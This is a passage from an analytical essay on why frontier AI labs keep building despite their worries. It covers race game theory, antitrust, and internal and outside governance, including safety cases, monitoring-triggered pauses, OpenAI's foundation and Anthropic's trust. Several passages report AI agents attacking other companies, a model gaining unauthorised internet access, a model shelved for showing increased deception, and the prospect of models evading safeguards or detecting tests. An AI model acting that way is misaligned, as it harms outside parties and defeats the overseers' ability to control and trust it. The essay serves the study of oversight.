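| Races | Slows | 80 | 10% | 60 | 35 |
| Slows | Races | 20 | 10% | 0 | −25 |
| Races | Races | 50 | 15% | 20 | −17.5 |

If the harm is 200, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both slowed down. A promise to slow down won't solve this unless something punishes cheating, because each company gains by breaking the promise.

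If the harm is 450, a company does better by matching what it expects its rival to do, whether that is slowing down or racing. Reliable information about the rival can then be enough for both to slow down. OpenAI described a problem of this kind on 30 November, when it said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. It also decided to publish its progress on perplexity, despite the commercial sensitivity. Publishing is sensible in this version of the game but would be a poor move in the prisoner's dilemma.

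If the harm exceeds 600, each company should slow down even if the other races. Anyone who takes extinction seriously would surely put the harm above six times the value of the market, so with these numbers they should stop alone. They can justify racing only if they believe that stopping alone would reduce the risk much less. If it reduced the risk only from 15% to 14.9%, the harm would have to exceed 30,000 before stopping made sense. If stopping alone gave a careless rival the lead and raised the risk to 17%, no amount of harm would justify it.

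Anthropic's case for staying in the race therefore depends heavily on how much worse its rivals would be. A company has an interest in thinking badly of its rivals' safety work, and its staff see little of that work.

A slowdown would also affect the companies differently. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to list its shares when it called for a slowdown. A company that is ahead loses less from a short delay, and it gains if an agreement keeps the companies in their current order. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* goes further, arguing that pacing would protect large companies from newcomers. Both articles could be right about who would benefit, but that wouldn't show that Amodei is insincere.

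### Antitrust law

Companies that want to slow down together have a real legal problem. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts judge such agreements in two ways. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But some agreements, including bare agreements to restrict output, are illegal "per se", which means that the court won't consider their benefits.

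A pact to develop AI more slowly could look like such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The law firm thinks a court would take a very different view of companies that invested jointly in safety research but each set their own timelines. Existing law gives research collaborations only partial protection.

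On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. They want triple damages and an injunction, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a waiver from antitrust law, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs treat both remarks as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. An executive who reads the complaint may conclude that it is safer not to discuss slowing down in public.

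Antitrust law applies to agreements, but it doesn't stop a company from delaying its own model, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done, or from asking Congress to impose limits on everyone. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". That seems too harsh when the companies are already in court, but antitrust law alone can't explain why a worried company keeps building at full speed.

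### Washington and Beijing

President Trump opposed slowing down. He called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's essay, according to The New Indian Express. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His opposition made a waiver or a law unlikely in the short term.

Some of the opposition in Washington came from the industry. The New Indian Express also says that in August, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called Trump and stopped a plan for a self-regulatory body, because they thought it would entrench the three leading labs. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceXAI, endorsed Amodei's essay a month later. He may have changed his mind, or he may support slowing down in general but oppose any body that could make his company slow down.

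David Sacks, another critic of Amodei's plan, replied that Anthropic and OpenAI needed nobody's permission to slow down. He is right, but this doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma. He also thinks legal liability already gives companies enough reason to prevent misalignment. Liability does give OpenAI a reason to stop its agents from hacking other companies, but no company could be held liable for human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue it.

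China is the harder case, because American companies can't observe its labs closely and neither country's courts could enforce a deal between them. The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In one of the model's outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. This ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when its chip supply is cut off. Sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing might therefore help more than Amodei's plan allows for. Export controls could still make a pause safer by lengthening the American lead.

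China's government-backed Global Times called the essay an attempt to preserve America's monopoly, according to Alberto. Amodei had given it some reason to, since he wants the United States to slow down while restricting China's access to advanced chips. But American companies can slow down somewhat without China's agreement. If the American lead is six months, a six-week delay uses up about a quarter of it. Competition with China is a serious argument against American companies alone halting indefinitely, but a weak one against a delay of a few weeks.

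### Which decisions the race argument explains

| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it | Does the race argument explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic calls for a way to pause together (June) | AI's growing role in building AI | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses some training (summer) | The attack on Hugging Face | No, since rivals hadn't agreed to stop |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra (September) | Its ordinary business | Yes |
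| Amodei calls for pacing (September) | Faster progress and the attack | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | A model's unauthorised internet access and poor test results | No |
| Pachocki proposes common limits (November) | An expected acceleration in 2027 | Yes |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (November) | No incident, according to Amodei | Only if Anthropic thought it could afford to lose some of its lead |

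Where the answer is yes, the decision would make sense even if everyone at the company had spoken freely, though that doesn't prove they did.

OpenAI's pauses are easier to explain because another incident would harm OpenAI itself. If its agents attack a second company, it faces lawsuits, angry customers and investigations, and its rivals don't share the damage. Avoiding that can easily justify a pause of a few weeks. A company has much less reason to act alone on superintelligence risk, because it bears all the disadvantages of a delay while everyone shares the benefit.

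The race argument is least convincing for the years before 2026. A company that wants to slow down but can't do so alone should campaign loudly for rules that also bind its rivals. Anthropic did some of this in 2023, when Amodei asked the Senate for a system of testing and auditing. But no frontier lab explicitly called for a coordinated pause mechanism until June 2026, and OpenAI lobbied against compulsory audits in several states.

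Amodei's own explanation is about research rather than rivals. He wrote in September that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable argument about research, but a pause would also have given Congress time to write an antitrust exemption and governments time to work out how to verify a deal. Amodei now wants the exemption and acknowledges that verification is difficult.

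His position in November also rests on more than the race argument. If every country agreed to stop, he would no longer worry about authoritarian states winning the race, but he would still expect great benefits from AI and believe that companies could build it safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone, which would show how much his opposition to a halt depends on rivals.

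### Incidents, staff or executives

Executives voiced their worries long before they slowed anything down. Altman wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world". In January 2026, Amodei published nearly 20,000 words on potentially catastrophic risks and said the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023, according to The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026). Neither statement led to a known pause in training.

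A slowdown followed the attack on Hugging Face within weeks. OpenAI's September pause also followed an incident, and Amodei gave the July attack as one of his two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of progress.

The effect of staff pressure is harder to judge. The July petition came after the attack, and Axios reported that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, so the company wasn't simply giving in to it. After Coxon resigned on 8 September, employees urged executives to pause development, six people told the New York Times. Amodei's essay appeared four days later, but the resignation can't have started the discussions behind it. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, Stan reported. The resignation may have affected when Amodei published, and it probably made it easier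 for the other chief executives to agree in public.

Staff may have had more influence on what the companies did after that. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff that month to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments, and asked those who stayed to think about how to use their leverage. The coalition has no publicly known success so far, although a company would have little reason to publicize that its staff had forced it to stop.

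Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that executives' own views can lead to action, because Amodei says that no incident caused it. But Anthropic had its own incidents in the summer and was under pressure from worried employees, so his views may not have been the only cause. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he is not satisfied with Anthropic's progress on security by January. If he does so while OpenAI is training a stronger model, the extension will be hard to explain as a reaction to an accident or as a gesture that risks little because Anthropic is ahead.

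## Changes to decision-making inside a company

Amodei can extend Anthropic's delay because he is worried and in charge. A worried lower-ranking employee needs a procedure that lets her concern affect the decision. There is little direct evidence on which procedures would work at a frontier lab. Most of the available evidence comes from experiments on students, from other industries, and from rules that OpenAI introduced only in the second half of 2026.

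### Written judgements and secret ballots

In a meeting, the first speaker influences everyone who follows, and a fact that only one reviewer knows may never come up. A company can reduce both problems by collecting written judgements before the meeting. Each reviewer estimates the chance that a launch will cause serious harm and gives her main reason, without seeing anyone else's answers. The chair then shows the group all the answers at once.

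Suppose five reviewers write down estimates of 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 30%. If the chief scientist had opened the meeting by saying 2%, the fifth reviewer might have said 5%, or nothing. The written estimates let the chair see that one person either knows something the others don't or has misunderstood something, and ask her which.

Asch's experiments offer some support for this. Students who heard the majority's answers but wrote down their own privately went along with the majority much less often. But writing doesn't help if all five reviewers are wrong for the same reason, and executives can still ignore the papers they receive.

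A secret ballot also hides who voted for what, which should help most where reviewers fear their managers. Judging by the committee calculations above, the benefit could be large. The main objection is the loss of accountability described earlier. Secrecy is also hard to keep on a committee of five, because members can usually guess who cast a lone vote against.

Sealed, signed judgements would keep some of the accountability. Lukyanov and Salakhov propose that every expert file a signed assessment that can't be changed later. An auditor publishes how many experts had a conflict of interest in each direction only after the assessments are filed. In their model, a few frank reports can be informative even on a very large panel, because outsiders who know how the panel leans can tell when some reports depart from that leaning. They don't claim that any institution does exactly this.

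A lab could adopt only the sealing, with someone outside the reviewers' chain of management keeping the signed judgements and opening them after an incident or a fixed number of years. A careless reviewer would eventually have to explain her vote, though not to the manager who decides her next bonus. This could hold reviewers to account if a model hacked another company, but not if it caused a catastrophe that nobody survived.

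### Assigned dissent

An employee who fears being called a troublemaker may find it easier to object if objecting is her job. The Catholic Church used to appoint an official, the devil's advocate, to argue against making someone a saint. Companies have copied the idea by assigning one person to argue against a plan, and the group has to answer her before it decides.

Charles Schwenk combined the experiments on devil's advocacy in a 1990 meta-analysis. People who received a devil's advocate's critique of a plan made better decisions than people who received only an expert's recommendation. The evidence was weaker for dialectical inquiry, in which someone develops a rival plan from opposite assumptions. Most of this research took place in laboratories and used problems whose answers the researchers could score, which isn't possible for forecasts about superintelligence.

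In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that groups produced more and better solutions when someone really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. The role-player was less effective even when the others knew that she believed what she was saying. In another experiment published that year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

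The two sets of findings are compatible, because Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with no critic, while Nemeth compared a devil's advocate with a sincere critic. Part of the difference between the two kinds of critic may be that a sincere objection is itself evidence. Suppose one launch in ten is dangerous, and a good researcher objects to 80% of dangerous launches and 10% of safe ones. Her objection should raise the estimated chance of danger from 10% to 47%, even before she gives her reasons. A devil's advocate objects to every launch, so only her arguments should change the estimate.

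The role of devil's advocate protects a worried employee because colleagues can't tell whether she means what she says, but they may take her less seriously for the same reason. A lab could keep some of the protection and some of the credibility by giving the role to someone who already has doubts and asking her to state her own estimate of the risk.

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 require a colleague to write a dissent report on the safety argument for a training run, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The colleague looks for flaws in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to respond. The report's value will depend on whom OpenAI picks, because a colleague who hopes to join the training team has a reason to report only minor flaws.

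### Safety cases

Thiokol's managers approved the Challenger launch when they couldn't prove that it would fail. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

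Companies can easily overlook the context in which a system was shown to be safe. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing defended a new subsystem on its 737 MAX by telling regulators that it had worked on a military tanker. The MAX version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. An AI company could make the same mistake by arguing that a model is safe to run as an agent with internet access because it was safe as a chatbot.

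Stelling and colleagues write that safety cases for frontier AI typically argue that the model can't do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. The first argument gets harder to make with every generation of models. A company that wanted to build superintelligence would have to rely on the other two, and a superintelligent model might be better at getting around safeguards than people are at designing them.

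On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

The documentation covers how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. After the dissent report, the case goes to several senior leaders, such as the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* also reports. If a new problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate the case, the company must immediately start a prepared plan to pause every run that depends on it. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning and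 don't cover deployment inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

OpenAI was already putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development, and that these requirements were slowing its releases. It has also built part of the rule into its software. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central system that must give permission before the software running a model can produce a response. Any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. If the system fails, it blocks every request until it is working again.

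None of this shows yet how strict the reviewers are. If every project passes review, the review could be a formality, or the teams could have prepared well. OpenAI did cancel GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests found more deception than in the previous model, but it announced this at about the same time as the guidelines, so the cancellation is weak evidence of how the guidelines work.

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. Kroll and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which staff treat carrying out the steps of risk management as an end in itself. The dissent report and the vetoes are OpenAI's answer to this problem. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thought full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of the current position. But because OpenAI gives all the vetoes to one level of management, he wanted the board and ordinary technical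 staff to have them too. He also doubted that the whole list would be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence.

A burden of proof also needs a standard of proof. One executive may think a 1% chance of catastrophe is acceptably safe while another insists on one in a million, and both can honestly sign a statement that the risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. If OpenAI set a strict standard for superintelligence, nobody could currently meet it, so the rule would amount to a halt. People who favour a halt would welcome that, but everyone else at the company would have a strong reason to keep the standard vague.

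### Limits fixed in advance

Proposing a pause is unpleasant because it means interrupting colleagues' work and arguing that the danger justifies the delay, just when the delay would hurt most. If the company agreed on a limit a year earlier, an employee only has to report that the model has crossed it.

Such rules require a company to stop work if a model can do a certain dangerous thing and the company lacks the safeguard required for it. All the early safety frameworks compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* included conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards were insufficient.

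OpenAI has applied the idea on a much shorter timescale. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes rules under which monitoring software watches what models do and alerts staff to likely breaches of critical security boundaries. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The engineer on duty doesn't have to argue that the model is dangerous or ask a vice-president for permission. The September guidelines also call for an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

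Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers, and the tighter security has caused what OpenAI calls significant costs and delays. But OpenAI accepted this when it had already been embarrassed by an incident. The pauses are also usually short and affect one job each, and a limit that could stop the whole company for a year is much harder to keep.

Anthropic gave up that kind of limit in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. That version dropped the original commitment to pause and left only the narrower promises to delay described at the start.

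Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training at Anthropic wouldn't help anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also said its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, because tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed one. It thought no single company could meet some of the strictest security requirements without government help, and that governments had been slow to act.

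Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he understood the change but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm because there was no fixed line. Stelling and colleagues had raised a related concern about frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors, since all the companies could lower their standards together. A simpler criticism is that a promise to stop is useful only if the company keeps it when stopping becomes expensive, and the company did not keep this one.

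I would be fair to say that Anthropic explained itself better than some of its competitors.

It published its reasons, whereas Stelling and colleagues found earlier revisions in the industry that weakened commitments without clear justification. Its reasoning also shows a weakness in any self-imposed limit. The limit spares employees from having to propose a pause, but executives can remove it if they stop believing in it.

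A fixed limit also shifts pressure onto the people who measure the model. Suppose a company must pause if a model succeeds at more than 19% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the model's true rate is 22%. In a test of 100 tasks, the model will stay within the limit by luck about 28% of the time. Nearly every test has some flaw, so the team can find fault with a result it dislikes without lying, then test again with fresh tasks. If it can run up to three tests in total, the chance of at least one passing result rises to about 62%.

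A company can solve part of the problem by fixing the number of tests in advance and leaving a margin. If it pauses at 12% instead, the same model has only about a 1% chance of avoiding a pause, even with three attempts, though the company will also stop some safe models. It can also treat doubt as a reason for caution. OpenAI extended its 30-minute rule to all use of Astra with tools once it determined that the model might have critical cyber capabilities, without waiting for proof.

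### Internal audit and separate reporting lines

When evaluators report to the head of research, their promotions depend on someone who wants the model finished. That manager may also decide how much of their findings the board sees. The engineers' objections to the Challenger launch never reached the officials who could have stopped it.

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, has argued that AI companies should copy the "three lines" model that banks and other large firms use to manage risk. The first line is the research and product teams, which manage the risks of their own work. The second is a risk or safety team that advises and challenges them. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the first two do their jobs and reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett suggests that auditors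 could find safety practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and receive complaints from whistleblowers.

An auditor in this system might check whether evaluators ran the tests that the safety framework requires, whether someone rewrote their conclusions, and whether the executives saw the dissent, but she doesn't decide whether to launch a model. Auditing therefore works well when objections aren't reaching executives, but poorly when executives have read and rejected them.

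Few companies had adopted much of this when Stelling and colleagues scored their frameworks. Seven of the twelve scored 0% for involving internal audit. Besides Anthropic, three companies mentioned something like an executive risk officer, but without details. Companies could also gain most by copying one another on governance, where the median score was 20% but a company that adopted the best practice on every point would have scored 75%. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so some may have had auditors that their frameworks didn't mention.

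Reporting lines differ between labs. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reports to the company's leadership and to a board committee on safety and security, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). Google DeepMind names several internal councils that could approve its response when a model reaches an alert threshold. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, auditors should have enough access to check whether a safety case is valid.

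OpenAI has moved some safety work closer to the teams that build its models. The case for this, given in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, is that a separate team often gets involved after the important decisions have been made, while a safety researcher on the project can spot a problem early. The case against is that she may be less willing to oppose people she works with every day. A company can have both safety researchers on the project and auditors outside it, but the researchers don't replace the auditors.

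Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practices. The last problem is serious in AI. A bank's auditors can compare its records with established rules, but there is no established way to test a model that may detect it is being tested. Auditors could still check simpler facts, such as whether the team ran the test it claims to have run.

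### Pay, promotion and praise

Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm describe a sailor on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson who reported that he had lost a tool on the deck. A loose tool can destroy a jet engine, so the ship sent its aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, the sailor received a formal commendation, even though he had made the mistake and disrupted the whole ship. Everyone on board learned that people who reported problems would be rewarded.

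AI companies could reward such reports too. Kroll and colleagues recommend that organisations accept and give incentives to "curmudgeons", people who criticise almost everything. In promotion reviews, a company could count finding and thoroughly documenting a flaw as an achievement, even if the flaw delayed a launch. Executives could also praise the person who found it in front of the staff who had to wait.

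Public criteria of this kind are rare. OpenAI's guidelines propose holding the senior leaders in charge of a training run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and reflecting this in their performance reviews. Microsoft told Congress in 2024 that security would determine a third of the individual performance part of its top executives' bonuses. That rule covers cybersecurity across the company, most of which is unrelated to superintelligence.

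These incentives can easily backfire. A company that rewards leaders for having no incidents gives them a reason not to record any. If it rewards staff for each problem they find, they will find many small ones. It is safer to reward the quality of a report, whether or not the danger turns out to be real, and to punish only concealment.

Bonuses are also small compared with shareholdings. If a research leader owns $10 million of shares and a delay lowers the price by 2%, she loses $200,000, so a $50,000 bonus for finding the flaw that caused the delay wouldn't cover her loss. A lab could pay the people who approve models mostly in cash, although it might then struggle to hire them. Praise and promotion may encourage people to report flaws more than money does, since the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed mentioned negative labels and damaged relationships more often than dismissal.

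### Staff who are ready to stop

All these procedures assume that a company can carry out a decision to pause. Raymond Arnold questioned this in *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* (2023). The piece discusses a common plan in which a lab builds AI in stages, uses each model to help make the next one safe, and stops if the next one looks too dangerous. Arnold asked whether the company would really stop, while much of the debate was about whether weaker AI could help align stronger AI.

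Staff who don't believe in the danger will look for ways around the safety rules. During a pause, managers have to find work for hundreds of idle researchers, who may otherwise continue improving the models unsupervised. Employees who don't know the plan for a pause may fear for their jobs and press their managers to avoid one. Leading researchers can resign and do the same work for a less careful company. Arnold concluded that everyone with power in a lab, including its best engineers, must treat being ready to stop as one of their main jobs.

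Arnold thought this kind of change would take years. His example was Genesis Health System, which served five hospitals in Iowa and reported a large fall in serious safety events after a programme to change its management and culture. The improvement took eight years. Some people expected dangerous AI sooner than that, so Arnold urged labs to begin at once and make the change one of their top three priorities.

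The example is weak, as Arnold partly admits. The figures come from the group's own report, he didn't know exactly what its "serious safety event rate" measured, and he wasn't sure he believed the results. The figures also aren't compared with those of similar hospitals that made no such effort. Even if they are right, they show only how long one group took, and a more determined one might be faster. On the other hand, hospitals have an easier task than AI labs. Their staff see quickly when a patient is harmed, and nobody on the staff wants patients to die, whereas many lab employees doubt that superintelligence is dangerous.

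OpenAI's pauses in 2026 count somewhat against Arnold's view. The company stopped important training twice within three months, without years of preparation and without a known wave of resignations. But its engineers had plenty of work rebuilding its security, and the second pause ended on 1 October. Arnold was worried about an indefinite pause, in which nobody can tell the staff when their old work will resume.

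David Robinson, a more recent insider, agrees with him about culture. Robinson helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and left after three and a half years. He wrote in The Atlantic that labs should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. He argued that specific rules weren't enough while the company rushed from one launch to the next. He also said this speed had made it nearly impossible to change the culture from inside, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

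If Robinson is right, a lab may have to slow down before it can build the habits that would let it stop. A short, planned pause could be useful practice. The company would learn what its staff would do during a pause, who would ignore the instruction, and whether its best researchers would leave. Anthropic's six-week delay may provide some of this experience, although its smaller experiments are continuing.

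The designs address different explanations for why a worried company goes ahead. Most would do little to weaken the race argument, because they don't affect what rivals do.

| Design | Explanation it would address | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Written judgements or secret ballots | Silence | Executives ignore the answers |
| Assigned dissent | Silence, and a sincere belief that the risk is small | Colleagues treat the objection as a performance |
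| Safety case before work continues | Lost in procedure | Nobody defines "acceptably safe" |
| Limits fixed in advance | Silence, and lost in procedure | Executives drop the limit, or staff retest until the model passes |
| Internal audit reporting to the board | Lost in procedure | The board agrees with the executives |
| Rewards for finding problems | Silence, and selection if critics stay longer | Shares outweigh the reward |
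| Staff agreement and practice in stopping | Selection, and a sincere belief that the risk is small | Researchers leave for a rival |

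## Outside checks and protected channels

Every reviewer in those procedures works for the company, and many own shares in it. An outsider without shares loses no money when a delay lowers the share price, and no manager can move her to a less interesting project for asking awkward questions. But outsiders have ties to the company too. A director may want another term, an auditor wants next year's contract, and an evaluator needs continued access. The value of an outside check therefore depends a good deal on who appoints, pays and can remove the outsiders.

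### OpenAI's nonprofit board

A nonprofit has controlled OpenAI's business since the business began in 2019. Under a structure announced on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit is called the OpenAI Foundation and the business is called OpenAI Group. The foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring for about a year. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions they obtained before agreeing not to object. The most important for this subject concerns the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Under a memorandum OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.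 The company must also give the committee, by contract, "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests.

If a researcher at OpenAI thinks a model is dangerous even though everyone has followed the rules, the committee has the authority to agree with her and act. However, the memorandum mentions halting only releases, and a model could escape control before then, during training or while only staff were using it. The committee also oversees model development, so its approval right may extend to training runs, but that depends on the exact wording of the contract.

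The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He sits on the foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's. When the restructuring took effect, every other foundation director, including Altman, sat on both. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, former OpenAI employee Page Hedley pointed out that this overlap undermines the foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors, because the foundation's directors would have to dismiss themselves.

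Delaware gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In September 2026, Paul Christiano joined Kolter as a foundation director without a company board seat and as a member of the safety committee. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation said he would recuse himself at the government center from all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI. The foundation has also put the heads of two banks, David Vélez and Robin Vince, on both boards. If nobody has left or changed seats, nine of the eleven foundation directors also sit on the board of the company they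 supervise.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI would not have appointed him if it were trying to keep worried people away from power. But he is one member of a committee, and he asked the world to judge OpenAI by results that outsiders can verify.

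The foundation also has money at stake. It held 26% of the company at the time of the restructuring, worth about $130 billion, so a delay that cut the company's value by 2% would have cost the foundation $2.6 billion. Its directors can't keep that money for themselves, but they may care a great deal about the charitable work it would fund.

The committee is not publicly known to have ever stopped a model. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when the restructuring was announced, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't settle whether the committee has real power, since CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributed that decision to the company. Executives may have expected the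 committee to refuse. An unused veto can still influence their decisions, but outsiders can't tell whether the committee would dare to use it.

Holding back one model is a much smaller step than removing Altman was in 2023, so the committee would probably meet less resistance from staff.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California can also step in. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in this case are all of humanity. California's must get 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to give up its sole right to appoint the company's directors, and a San Francisco court can hear disputes over the California memorandum. But each official answers to the voters of only one state. The memorandum begins with several paragraphs on the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to California, so the state has its own reasons to want the company to prosper.

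### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's outside trustees mainly choose the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law allows directors of a public benefit corporation to put the public ahead of profit, but doesn't make them answer to the public if they fail to. The trust is meant to supply that accountability. It is designed to have five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors.

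The trust holds a special share that earns nothing but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reported, citing the company's prospectus, that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. To remove him, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected or replace them with people who agreed. That might change the company's direction over several months, but it is poorly suited to stopping a launch planned for the following week.

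The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the board had seven seats on 7 October 2026, shortly before Anthropic went public, and the trust had filled three of its four. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela, and a representative of investors. A vote that divided the two groups would have ended three to three, and the chief executive could break ties.

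Since the listing, the seven founders have held 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that in October the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The trust chose both. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee that nominates directors, which Nasdaq's rules would normally reserve for independent directors.

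It is harder to establish who can overrule the trustees, because Anthropic hasn't published the trust's governing agreement. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described a failsafe that lets a supermajority of stockholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority grows over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized Anthropic for not disclosing the required percentages and suspected that they would make the company look bad. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

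Stockholders have a fair argument for some failsafe, since five people who choose their own successors could also make bad decisions. But that doesn't justify keeping the percentages secret.

When OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023, Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. That is less reassuring to people who want outsiders to be able to stop the company quickly than it is to investors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or blocked a model.

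| | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | The foundation's board, which includes the chief executive | The existing trustees |
| Financial interest | The foundation owns a large stake in the company | None for the trustees |
| Who could weaken it | The foundation's board, after notifying California | A supermajority of stockholders |
| What it can do about a model | Halt its release | Replace most of the directors, who could then stop it |

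### A dangerous plan that breaks no rules

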